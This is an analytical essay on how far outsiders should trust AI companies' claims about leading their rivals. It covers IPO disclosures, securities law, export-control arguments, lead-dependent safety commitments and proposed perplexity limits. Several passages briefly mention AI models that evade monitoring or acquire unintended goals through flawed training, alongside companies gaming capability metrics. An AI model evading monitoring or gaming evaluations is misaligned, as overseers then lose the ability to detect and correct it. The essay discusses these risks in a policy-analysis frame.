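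The story is also hard to disprove because people define AGI so differently. AI Now cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits, which is not what most researchers mean by the term. Amodei's appeal to investors before Anthropic's IPO was even vaguer. In the company's promotional video, he said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He also talked about the need to manage AI's risks. His statement gives no date and depends on a condition, so nobody could score it as a forecast.

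Stories like this can raise money and then disappoint. AI Now gives the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the American government spent a billion dollars in the 1980s. Supporters promised general advances in AI and new military capabilities, and played on fears that Japan would dominate the field, but the program failed even by its own standards.

High expectations can also make good news look bad. In October 2026, OpenAI lowered its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The new target was still 47% above its March valuation, but the headlines were about the cut. A company whose investors expect that much will find it hard to admit that a rival has caught up.

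Parts of AI Now's critique are out of date. It describes AI models as shallow, but they have since proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. It also cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The researchers may still be right about that, but AI has advanced much further than the critique implied it would.

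The larger problem is that AI Now shows that companies benefit from the belief but doesn't show that they hold it because of the benefit. They may have based it on the same evidence everyone else has.

AI leaders can also reply that they believed in powerful AI long before they had anything to sell. OpenAI, then a non-profit with no product, said in its December 2015 launch statement that it was "hard to fathom" how much human-level AI could benefit society, or damage it. Shane Legg was forecasting human-level AI by 2028 when few investors were interested in the subject.

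This is a good reply to the charge that companies invented AGI for marketing. It is less convincing as evidence that money had no influence, because OpenAI needed donors in 2015 and Legg's start-up needed investors. It also concerns only the technology. Believing in 2015 that AI would transform the world was no reason to think OpenAI would build it first, and three years later Musk told its founders that they had no chance without far more money. The early statements therefore aren't evidence that today's claims about leads are free from financial pressure.

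### Why the same error can have different causes

A wrong forecast doesn't show whether a company deceived its investors, itself, or both. Suppose a company announces a four-month lead and turns out to have none. The error is four months whether it believed the announcement, knew it had no lead, or believed it had a two-month lead and added two more months for the investors.

The cause matters because deception and self-deception need different remedies. A company that is honestly mistaken may improve if somebody shows it how often its past forecasts were wrong, but one that is knowingly exaggerating will stop only if the consequences get worse.

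A company's internal forecasts can help show whether it believes what it tells investors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI has forecast annualized revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of December. At the end of November the figure was about $50 billion, no higher than two months earlier. Revenue was also nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal projections. If OpenAI expected to meet those projections, it had misled itself as well as its investors. But they may have been deliberately ambitious targets for its staff.

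A company's financial decisions are also evidence of whether it believes its forecasts. Anthropic's $900 billion of spending commitments suggest that it believes it will grow, because the contracts could ruin it if the growth doesn't come. But its investors would share the losses. The French founders who accepted risky short-term loans gave stronger evidence of sincerity, because they could have lost their own firms.

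A better test would compare companies that need outside money with companies that don't. Google and Meta have long paid for AI out of their own profits, but there are too few companies to compare, and they differ in too many other ways. The distinction is also becoming less clear. Axios reports that even Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI.

Anthropic's flotation is an imperfect natural experiment, because two things changed at almost the same time. The company suddenly has far more money than it had in October, and it became subject to stricter rules on what it tells investors. If it now becomes more modest about its lead, either less pressure to raise money or the stricter rules could be the reason.

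## What do companies say when exaggeration is costly or a smaller lead suits them?

A forecast alone doesn't show whether a company believes it or is exaggerating, so it helps to compare it with what the company tells people who don't want good news, or writes in documents that could get it sued. If the forecast changes with the audience or the penalty, part of it is strategic. A company that makes the same forecast in private and under threat of a lawsuit more likely believes it, though it may still be wrong.

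By this test, Anthropic probably believes that AI will do more and more of the work of building better AI, because it makes similar claims in blog posts and in its prospectus. Its claims about its rivals vary more with the audience. Companies also sometimes benefit more from claiming a small lead than a big one. For example, a company lobbying for export controls wants officials to think that their country is ahead but could easily be overtaken.

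### How much a changed forecast reveals

Suppose a founder privately believes that her company has a 50% chance of having the best model next year. She tells investors 70%. Her lawyers are worried about lawsuits, so the prospectus implies only 35%. An outsider sees a gap of:

70 − 35 = 35 points

Twenty of those points are exaggeration and the other fifteen are legal caution, but the outsider can't work out that split from the two figures. The gap shows that at least one statement differs from what she believes, but not which one.

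The test also doesn't detect self-deception. If the founder has convinced herself that the 70% forecast is right and her lawyers let her publish it, the gap is zero even though the forecast is 20 points higher than her evidence supports.

Statements made years apart are harder to compare because the facts may have changed, so the most useful pairs of statements come from the same few months.

### What American law punishes

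The Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstates an important fact or omits one that readers need to avoid being misled. Investors who lose money can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Investors in a private funding round who sue under the main federal anti-fraud rule must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. A careless false claim therefore carries more legal risk in a prospectus than in a pitch deck.

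In 1995 Congress gave listed companies a *safe harbor* for forward-looking statements, which protects a company if it surrounds a forecast with meaningful warnings or if its accusers can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), so Anthropic's prospectus didn't have this protection, although courts can still take a prospectus's warnings into account. The safe harbor does cover forecasts on earnings calls once a company's shares are listed. If Anthropic's executives sound bolder about their lead on those calls than in the prospectus, the reason may simply be that they face less legal risk.

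Many claims about a lead are opinions, such as "we believe our models are the best". The Supreme Court ruled in 2015, in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The company can still be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion or if it hides facts that undermine it. An AI company that called itself the leader and left out its own tests showing a rival ahead would be taking a much bigger legal risk than one whose founder was sincerely overconfident.

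The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has also brought cases over *AI washing*, false claims about using AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 between them to settle such charges. In April 2025 the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contractors did so by hand.

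All three cases are about what a product did at the time. A regulator can check that, but nobody can check in the same way whether a company will have the best model next year. The law therefore deters lies about existing products more than it deters optimistic forecasts of a lead.

The SEC doesn't vouch for a prospectus before investors read it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Companies word a prospectus carefully because they might be sued later.

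### Anthropic's prospectus and its earlier pitch

Anthropic predicted in its 2023 pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company still told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier intelligence. But the deck described the rewards of having the best model, whereas the prospectus warns what could happen to a company that doesn't have it.

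Anthropic no longer sounds as if any company is too far ahead to catch. Ortutay and Condon (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public* that it may use some of the money from the share sale to buy other businesses and build infrastructure to compete with rivals. They list OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and newer American and Chinese start-ups among its competitors. According to Zhou (2026) in *The China Clause*, Anthropic also warns in the filing that competitors in less regulated countries may innovate and grow faster, and that rivals who copy its models through distillation may be able to sell similar products for less.

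These warnings are hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of the deck, that nobody can catch the leader. But Anthropic could have believed that when it wrote the deck and changed its mind after seeing rivals catch up with one leader after another.

Some of the caution describes things that had already happened. Parekh reports that Anthropic expects its revenue growth to slow, possibly significantly. But its quarterly revenue growth had already slowed, from more than 100% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and the company had shown investors the third-quarter figure before it filed. The warning therefore shows less modesty than it would if growth had not yet slowed.

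Other warnings cover both possible outcomes. Mills notes that Anthropic admits that it once underestimated its need for computing power and warns that it could also overestimate demand and pay for machines it doesn't use. The company can hardly avoid one mistake or the other, so readers can predict very little from the two warnings together.

Anthropic has been much more consistent about AI that builds AI. In May 2026 its co-founder Jack Clark said there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). A month later the company wrote in a blog post that AI able to improve itself might come sooner than expected (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic writes that its models produce "a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform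 our research" (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

That passage is about the present, and Anthropic could be liable if it were false. Clark's forecast goes much further, and he risked only embarrassment by making it. The prospectus is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic has already automated some of its research than that Clark's date is right. But if Mowshowitz is right that the filing makes self-improving AI the core of the business plan, Anthropic told shareholders that their money depends on it. That would be odd if the company thought the idea was only good publicity.

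Anthropic may have toned down its warnings about AI's dangers when writing for shareholders in its IPO filing. Mills calls the filing's risk factors the wildest in IPO history, since they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays the danger down quite a lot, because Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company. Only Mowshowitz's comparison tests whether Anthropic changed its message for shareholders, because he compares the filing with what Anthropic says elsewhere, while Mills compares Anthropic with other companies that have gone public. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Shareholders can skip a general warning about existential risk much more easily than a number like that.

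### Why a prospectus may be too pessimistic

Anthropic's section on risks runs to about 69,800 words, by Mills' count, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. The next longest on Mills' chart, at 50,400 words, comes from the quantum computing company Quantinuum, so new technology may need more explaining, and the word counts don't measure how worried each company was. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies IPOs, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

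Lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of. Investors may sue if a risk they left out happens, whereas including one that never happens only makes the document more tedious to read.

Risk factors also rarely give probabilities. A company could write "A competitor may develop a better model" whether it puts the chance at 5% or 95%. Reading that sentence as a confession that the company expects to lose is as much a mistake as taking its pitch deck literally.

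A change between filings would be more informative. Lawyers are about as cautious one year as the next, so a new warning in Anthropic's next annual report would probably reflect a change in the business. Until then, the most useful parts of the prospectus are its statements about the present, because they have to be true and aren't hedged with "may".

### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Lawyers don't review private messages, and the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI made many such messages public. On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote to his co-founders that OpenAI was heading for certain failure relative to Google. On 20 February OpenAI announced that he was leaving its board. It said that Tesla was doing more work on AI and that his departure would avoid a future conflict of interest.

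The conflict was real, so the explanation wasn't false. But a researcher deciding whether to join OpenAI that month couldn't have learned from the announcement what Musk, its most famous backer, thought of its chances. Musk's private forecast and OpenAI's public account were only three weeks apart, so new facts are unlikely to explain the difference.

The private forecast was not necessarily the honest one. Musk wanted to fold OpenAI into Tesla, and Greg Brockman, who sent the more hopeful reply, wanted more staff and hardware. Both men were writing to people who could give them what they wanted, as founders do when they pitch to investors.

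In December 2018, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant without a dramatic change at 0%. He had already left OpenAI and had less to gain from frightening anyone, which makes it more likely that he meant the estimate, even though it was too precise.

### When a smaller lead is more useful

Employees may work harder if they think they are behind, so a new owner who wants programmers to hurry has a reason to tell them that whether or not it is true. Musk may have had this motive when he told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind, though the remark sounds more candid than his public praise of Grok 4.6 the same month.

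Having strong rivals also helps a company accused of monopoly. In September 2025 a federal judge imposed much milder remedies on Google's search business than the American government had requested, partly because of new competition from AI chatbots. Google had a strong incentive to emphasize ChatGPT's quality in court, but also to tell shareholders that Gemini was better.

Close rivals can also give a company an excuse to keep training models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models while competitors pressed ahead, according to Fortune (2026). The argument would be weaker if Anthropic were two years ahead, because it could pause and still be first.

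A company that wants government help against foreign competitors does best to claim a moderate lead, because officials are most likely to act if they think the lead is worth having and about to disappear. Restricting China's access to chips might seem too late if China had already caught up, and would seem unnecessary if it were ten years behind.

### Anthropic on China in 2028

In *2028*, a May 2026 paper for policymakers, Anthropic estimates that the best American models are "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones. It then imagines two versions of 2028. If the United States tightens its export controls and stops Chinese developers from distilling American models, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead. If it doesn't, Chinese models could be nearly as good.

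The argument depends on computing power:

- American controls keep the best chips, and the machines for making them, out of China. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.
- A developer with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better methods. Its models then help to build their successors, which turns a lead in chips into a lasting lead in AI.
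- Chinese developers have kept up so far by smuggling chips, renting foreign data centers and distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If the United States closed these routes, it would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector, according to one study that Anthropic cites.

The estimate for 2026 is modest, given that Epoch AI has measured an average gap of seven months since 2023. The forecast of a 24-month lead in 2028 is bolder. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that lead would be 28 points, more than the 20 points that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.

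A big advantage in computing power hasn't yet produced a lead of that size. Anthropic says this is because Chinese developers got around the rules. That may be right, but nobody has seen what happens when developers can't get around them.

The forecast will also be hard to score. Anthropic can credit the controls if America is 18 months ahead in 2028, or say the government did too little if the lead is only three months. The result would clearly count against the paper only if the United States did most of what Anthropic asks and the gap stayed the same.

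Five months later, Anthropic was writing about some of the same subjects for investors. Zhou's account of the prospectus makes it possible to compare the two:

| Subject | For policymakers, May 2026 | For investors, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Helps Chinese developers stay close | Could make Anthropic's models less distinctive and help rivals undercut it |
| Controls on chips | Have worked, and should be tighter | Have affected chip supplies worldwide, and could change the price of computing power |
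| Restrictions on models | Would stop Chinese developers from copying them | Made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and could do so again |
| Rules on AI companies | Harder to pass if China is close behind | Could let competitors in less regulated countries move faster |

Anthropic gives officials and investors the same account of distillation, so it probably believes that copying threatens its position. When it discusses export controls, it stresses the benefits when addressing officials and the drawbacks when addressing investors. These accounts don't contradict each other, since controls can hurt Chinese developers and also inconvenience Anthropic, and a section on risks is supposed to describe drawbacks. But someone who read only one of the documents would miss part of Anthropic's view.

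Anthropic would gain a lot if the government took its advice. Chinese developers offer cheap open-weight models that compete with Claude, and having fewer chips would make those models harder to improve. A law against distillation would protect Anthropic's most valuable product, and government support for AI exports would help it sell that product abroad. But treating AI as a matter of national security can also hurt Anthropic. In June, a month after the paper, the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off every customer until the department lifted the restrictions.

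The Chinese executives cited in Anthropic's paper have interests as well. The paper quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge", and it reports that heads of Chinese AI developers fear falling further behind without them. Anthropic treats these remarks as confirmation that the export controls work, but it suspects Chinese officials and state media of trying to influence Washington when they call the controls futile.

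That suspicion is reasonable, but an executive who blames a chip shortage also has a good excuse for a disappointing model and a good argument for more chips. The executives' remarks are still better evidence than the officials', because the executives are admitting a weakness that could deter their own investors.

### Is there a race to win?

Five days after Anthropic's paper came out, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) objected in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that the contest Anthropic describes isn't a race, because a race needs a finish line and AI has none. They argue that a country could win permanently only by using its advantage to disable its rival for good, which would mean something like a war.

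In its paper, Anthropic also expects an ongoing contest, and warns that the word "race" can give the false impression that one side will conclusively win. The disagreement is about whether a lead can last.

Arbel and Tokson think taking the lead in AI tends to help competitors catch up, because knowledge leaks. Their main example is OpenAI's o1. OpenAI revealed little about its method, but releasing the model showed competitors what direction to pursue, and DeepSeek followed with R1 within months.

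They admit that some technologies spread slowly. Leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which chipmakers use to print the finest circuits, have lasted for decades because a rival needs factories, huge investment and skills that people learn only by doing the work. This helps Anthropic's case more than they acknowledge, since Anthropic wants to defend America's lead in chips, and the most advanced chips depend on that lithography. Both arguments could be right, one about methods, which spread within months, and the other about chip factories, which take longer to replicate. The length of a lead in AI therefore depends on whether the follower lacks the methods or the factories.

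Self-improving AI is the best argument for a lasting lead, and Arbel and Tokson take it seriously. They reply that technologies usually bring diminishing returns, that hardware and electricity will limit progress, and that rivals will catch up once their own systems start improving themselves. Suppose two companies are tied, and self-improvement would triple the pace of progress from 14 points a year to 42. If one company starts six months before the other, its advantage when the second company starts is:

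(42 − 14) × 0.5 = 14 points

From then on both improve by 42 points a year, so the follower stays 14 points, or four months, behind. That lead is useful but ordinary. It will keep growing only if progress keeps accelerating as the models improve, so that the company in front is always moving faster. Anthropic's forecast of a lasting lead is much easier to believe if that happens, and nobody knows yet whether it will.

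Arbel and Tokson also overstate how quickly the order changes. They describe companies reshuffling leaderboard positions every month, but on Epoch's index, first place passed from one company to another nine times between February 2024 and July 2026, or about once every three months.

They stand to gain from their claim too, though much less than an AI company does. They want the government to weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules as it does for medicines or cars, and the case for such rules is stronger if a few months' delay does America little harm. They were also about to publish a longer article on the subject.

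Politicians and lobbyists cite the race as a reason for light regulation. Arbel and Tokson quote Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China by out-innovating it instead of adopting "European style regulations". They also quote advertisements that used the fear of China to promote a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Such a ban would save AI companies money and trouble.

The same fear can therefore support opposite policies. Anthropic uses it to ask for more government control over chips, and the lobbyists use it to ask for less over AI companies. Their motives are a good reason to check their figures, but they don't change the size of the gap between American and Chinese models.

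## Which safety decisions depend on a company's own estimate of its lead?

Anthropic has promised to delay its most capable models if it is clearly ahead, and OpenAI may change its safeguards if a rival releases a risky model without them. Each company decides for itself whether its condition applies. Outsiders check some of the reasoning, but no outsider has to confirm how far ahead the company is.

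A wrong estimate can therefore compromise safety as well as disappoint investors. A company that overrates its lead may pause for too long and let a less careful rival overtake it. If it underrates its lead, it may rush out a model it had time to make safer.

### Anthropic's promise to delay

Until February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the promises Anthropic abandoned included one not to move ahead if doing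 so would be dangerous.

The version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has three commitments that depend on competitors:

| What Anthropic has to find | What it promises to do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
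| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

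Anthropic hasn't promised any delay if it is level with a careless rival. It writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, but it doesn't commit to doing so. Close competition is also the most likely situation, since leads between the top companies have usually lasted weeks or months.

Anthropic needs much stronger evidence to start a delay than to end one. To start one, it must have "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It can end the delay once it no longer believes that its lead is significant. It doesn't define "soon" or "significant" in months, so two honest executives could disagree about whether the promise to delay applies to a three-month lead.

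The promise gives Anthropic a reason to understate its lead, while investors and recruits give it a reason to overstate it. An executive who told investors the company was far ahead would have trouble telling staff it couldn't wait. Overplacement could even make Anthropic more cautious here, because a company that wrongly thinks it is ahead would delay when it didn't have to.

### Who checks Anthropic's judgment?

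Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, decide whether its risk assessment is good enough. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. If Anthropic uses that argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must also publish what it knows about how its current and future models compare with competitors'.

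Anthropic must get an outside review when it has a highly capable model and has cut so much from its public risk report that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish their disagreements. At least 200 employees also see the full report. Each year, an outside firm separately reviews only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

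These are serious checks on Anthropic's claims about its own models, but much weaker checks on its claims about its lead, because a reviewer who can read every secret document at Anthropic still can't see what OpenAI is training. METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI models, has published an independent assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The assessment helps establish whether Anthropic has a highly capable model, but not whether a competitor is about to have one. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgment.

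### OpenAI's right to adjust

OpenAI's condition depends on what a rival has released. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI wrote that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI has since published a separate framework for its legal obligations, but describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

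An outsider can check part of this condition, because a release is public. Anthropic has to guess what rivals will soon develop, while OpenAI can test rivals' models once they are on sale. But OpenAI would still be judging a competitor's safeguards from the outside, with a commercial interest in finding them inadequate. According to The Decoder, an internal group of safety advisers makes recommendations and OpenAI's management makes the final decision. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, but it did not promise to get anyone's permission first.

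Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked the clause as soon as OpenAI announced it. One worry is that a single reckless company could weaken both OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments, even if it wasn't in first place. If a third company released a highly capable model with hardly any safeguards, OpenAI could relax its requirements. Anthropic would no longer have to match its competitors' safety, because that promise applies only if every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained.

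### Spending a lead on safety

A company that is ahead can slow down to make its model safer and still finish first. With a six-month lead, it could spend four months on testing, monitoring and protecting the model from theft, and have two months to spare. The best choice of safety work depends on how much time the company has. In one month it might fix known weaknesses and restrict who can use the model. In a year it could train the model again by a safer method, or find out why it misbehaves instead of just blocking the bad behavior.

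In late November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model at least six weeks late, in January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the ECI, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Anthropic's best public model was level with OpenAI's at the time, so a company evidently doesn't need a clear lead to take a short pause, though a six-month pause would be much riskier.

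### When the lead is shorter than the company thinks

Suppose a company believes it is six months ahead of its rival and pauses for four months, but its true lead is only two. The rival catches up halfway through the pause and is ahead for the rest of it.

The mistake could come entirely from the rival's release delay. If the rival keeps each model private for four months, a true lead of two months looks like six. This is what happens if the rival keeps advancing at a steady pace and the company resumes at that pace after month four:

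| Months since the pause began | True lead | Lead the company sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 months | 6 months |
| 2 | None | 4 months |
| 4 | 2 months behind | 2 months |
| 6 | 2 months behind | 2 months |

The company sees exactly the two-month lead it planned to have. The rival's releases don't reveal the mistake, so Anthropic's rule of stopping once it no longer believes it is ahead wouldn't help. The company needs to know about the rival's unreleased models. If it could do the safety work while running its other research at half speed, it would lose only two months of progress and end up level with the rival.

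A company deciding how long to pause also needs to know how uncertain its lead is, even if its estimate is right on average. Suppose it thinks its lead is equally likely to be two months or six. The average is four, but if it pauses for four months, it has an even chance of ending up two months behind. If it is determined not to be overtaken, it can pause for only two. Overprecision, or being too sure of an estimate, is dangerous because it leads the company to leave too little margin.

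If a company pauses and an equally careful rival overtakes it, the company loses business but the world may be no worse off. If the rival is careless, the most advanced model then has weaker safeguards than it would have had without the pause. A company may also overrate its caution relative to its rivals', and then it will find a reason to refuse almost any pause.

### When the lead is longer than the company thinks

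Suppose a company thinks it is level with its rival but is really four months ahead. Its researchers ask for three months to fix a model that sometimes evades monitoring. Management refuses because it expects the rival to overtake. The company releases the model with the fault, though it could have taken the three months and still been a month ahead.

This mistake is also hard to notice, because the company stays in first place and its executives may conclude that refusing the pause kept them there.

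If a company exaggerates to investors how far ahead its next model will be, some competitors may believe it and cut short their safety work to keep up. The exaggeration can then make AI more dangerous even if no investor believes the claim.

Overestimating a lead can occasionally have a good result. If two equally advanced companies each believe they are four months ahead, and both pause for three months, they stay level and both end up with safer models. If they knew they were level, they might each be afraid to pause. The good result depends on both companies making the same mistake and acting on it, so companies should not count on it.

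### Restricting Mythos

Anthropic also used a lead when it limited Claude Mythos to selected users. A model that can find and exploit vulnerabilities helps attackers as well as defenders. Keeping it from the general public made sense if defenders could repair their systems before similar models became widely available.

Defenders had less time than "far ahead" suggested, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on the UK AI Security Institute's tests five weeks after the leak. But Anthropic didn't need a long lead for restricting Mythos to be worthwhile. A few weeks are enough to fix some of the worst faults, and if a rival catches up early, the main cost to Anthropic is the sales it gave up. The greater danger is to defenders who took the company's description literally and planned to finish their repairs in the autumn.

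### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare developers and set shared safety standards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on limits to how smart AI gets, with safeguards required before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

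At each point in a text, a model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came, then:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(*p*)

A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance scores 0.69, and one that always gives it 60% scores 0.51, so lower is better. Researchers also call this number *pretraining loss* because they measure it after a model has learned from large amounts of text but before reinforcement learning, when the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

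OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the old pace, the industry would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the loss of today's best model. At the new pace, OpenAI would reach it in about four months.

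Anthropic replied on 4 December through its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. His main evidence compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, as reported by Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*:

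| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3, and loss does not reflect it at all. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the better model. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

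Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models unintended goals. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would track finished models' capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

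His other objection is that companies could game the number. A company trying to stay within the limit wants its loss to look worse than it is, and Kaplan thinks it could change its training to achieve that at almost no cost and without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example: a model that never uses the letter Z. The model can still be extremely capable, but it gives Z a probability of zero, and −ln(0) is infinite, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite. An auditor would catch that immediately, but would find it harder to decide whether a company that had changed how it splits text into tokens was cheating or had found a better method.

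Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they expect auditors to notice the worst cheating and think an imperfect standard could improve over time. That seems right if the alternative is no limit, though Kaplan's figures are a strong reason not to use loss alone.

### Would shared measurements replace self-assessment?

Shared measurements could correct one of the main honest mistakes companies make about their lead, because companies can measure their unreleased models. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". The companies still measure loss on different data, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset.

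Even then, Anthropic would have to judge whether a competitor will *soon* develop a highly capable model, which it can't determine from a current score. A limit on loss could also hide a lead. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's concern that labs would spend their time at the limit finding better ways to train models. If two companies stop at the limit but one has a year's worth of unused improvements, they will look level until the limit rises and that company quickly moves ahead.

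Companies would certainly try to manage the new number, aiming for a good score when they raise money and a bad one when they are close to a safety limit. Using the same published score for both purposes would make manipulation harder, because a company that made its model look weak to regulators would also make it look weak to investors. A company could still get around this by reporting a poor loss and advertising excellent results on other benchmarks.

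Outsiders can't reliably detect a biased estimate from public information. Faisal reports that on the day of Kaplan's reply, Anthropic revealed it had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ calculations, far below outside estimates. Kaplan proposes placing independent auditors inside the labs to verify measurements of models that outsiders can't use. Auditors with access to several companies could compare their unreleased models directly, which no single company can do. They could tell Anthropic whether it was more than three months ahead of OpenAI without revealing anything else about OpenAI's work.

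Pachocki didn't name anyone to judge whether companies had kept to the limits or reached the safety milestone. Without an outside judge, each company would still be assessing its own progress, though with better data.

Anthropic would prefer that outside bodies decide which developers must show that their models are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. In its policy, it recommends strict standards for the whole industry but won't promise to follow them alone. If every developer had to meet the same standard before going further, none would need to know who was ahead in order to slow down safely. If some developers weren't bound by the standard, the others would still need to estimate their lead over them.

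## How far should an outsider discount a company's forecast?

An outsider should usually treat a company's claim about its lead as weak evidence and expect the lead to be fairly typical in length. If a company says it is 12 months ahead, three months may be a better guess. But a company whose past claims were accurate deserves much more trust. Outsiders would also have been less accurate if they had discounted some other forecasts, such as those for next year's revenue.

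A sensible discount takes five steps:

1. Restate the claim so that events could prove it wrong.
2. Find similar past cases and see how they turned out.
3. Correct the claim for the usual error in claims like it.
4. Average the corrected claim with the past cases, giving it more weight if such claims have been reliable.
5. Look for measurements by somebody other than the company, and revise the estimate.

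### Turning a boast into a forecast

A company that says "we are a year ahead" hasn't specified whom it is ahead of, or at what. An outsider could restate the claim as "no rival will release a model that matches our current best on the ECI before December 2027". The company may object that it meant its unreleased models, or only cybersecurity. That objection is useful because the company then has to explain what it meant.

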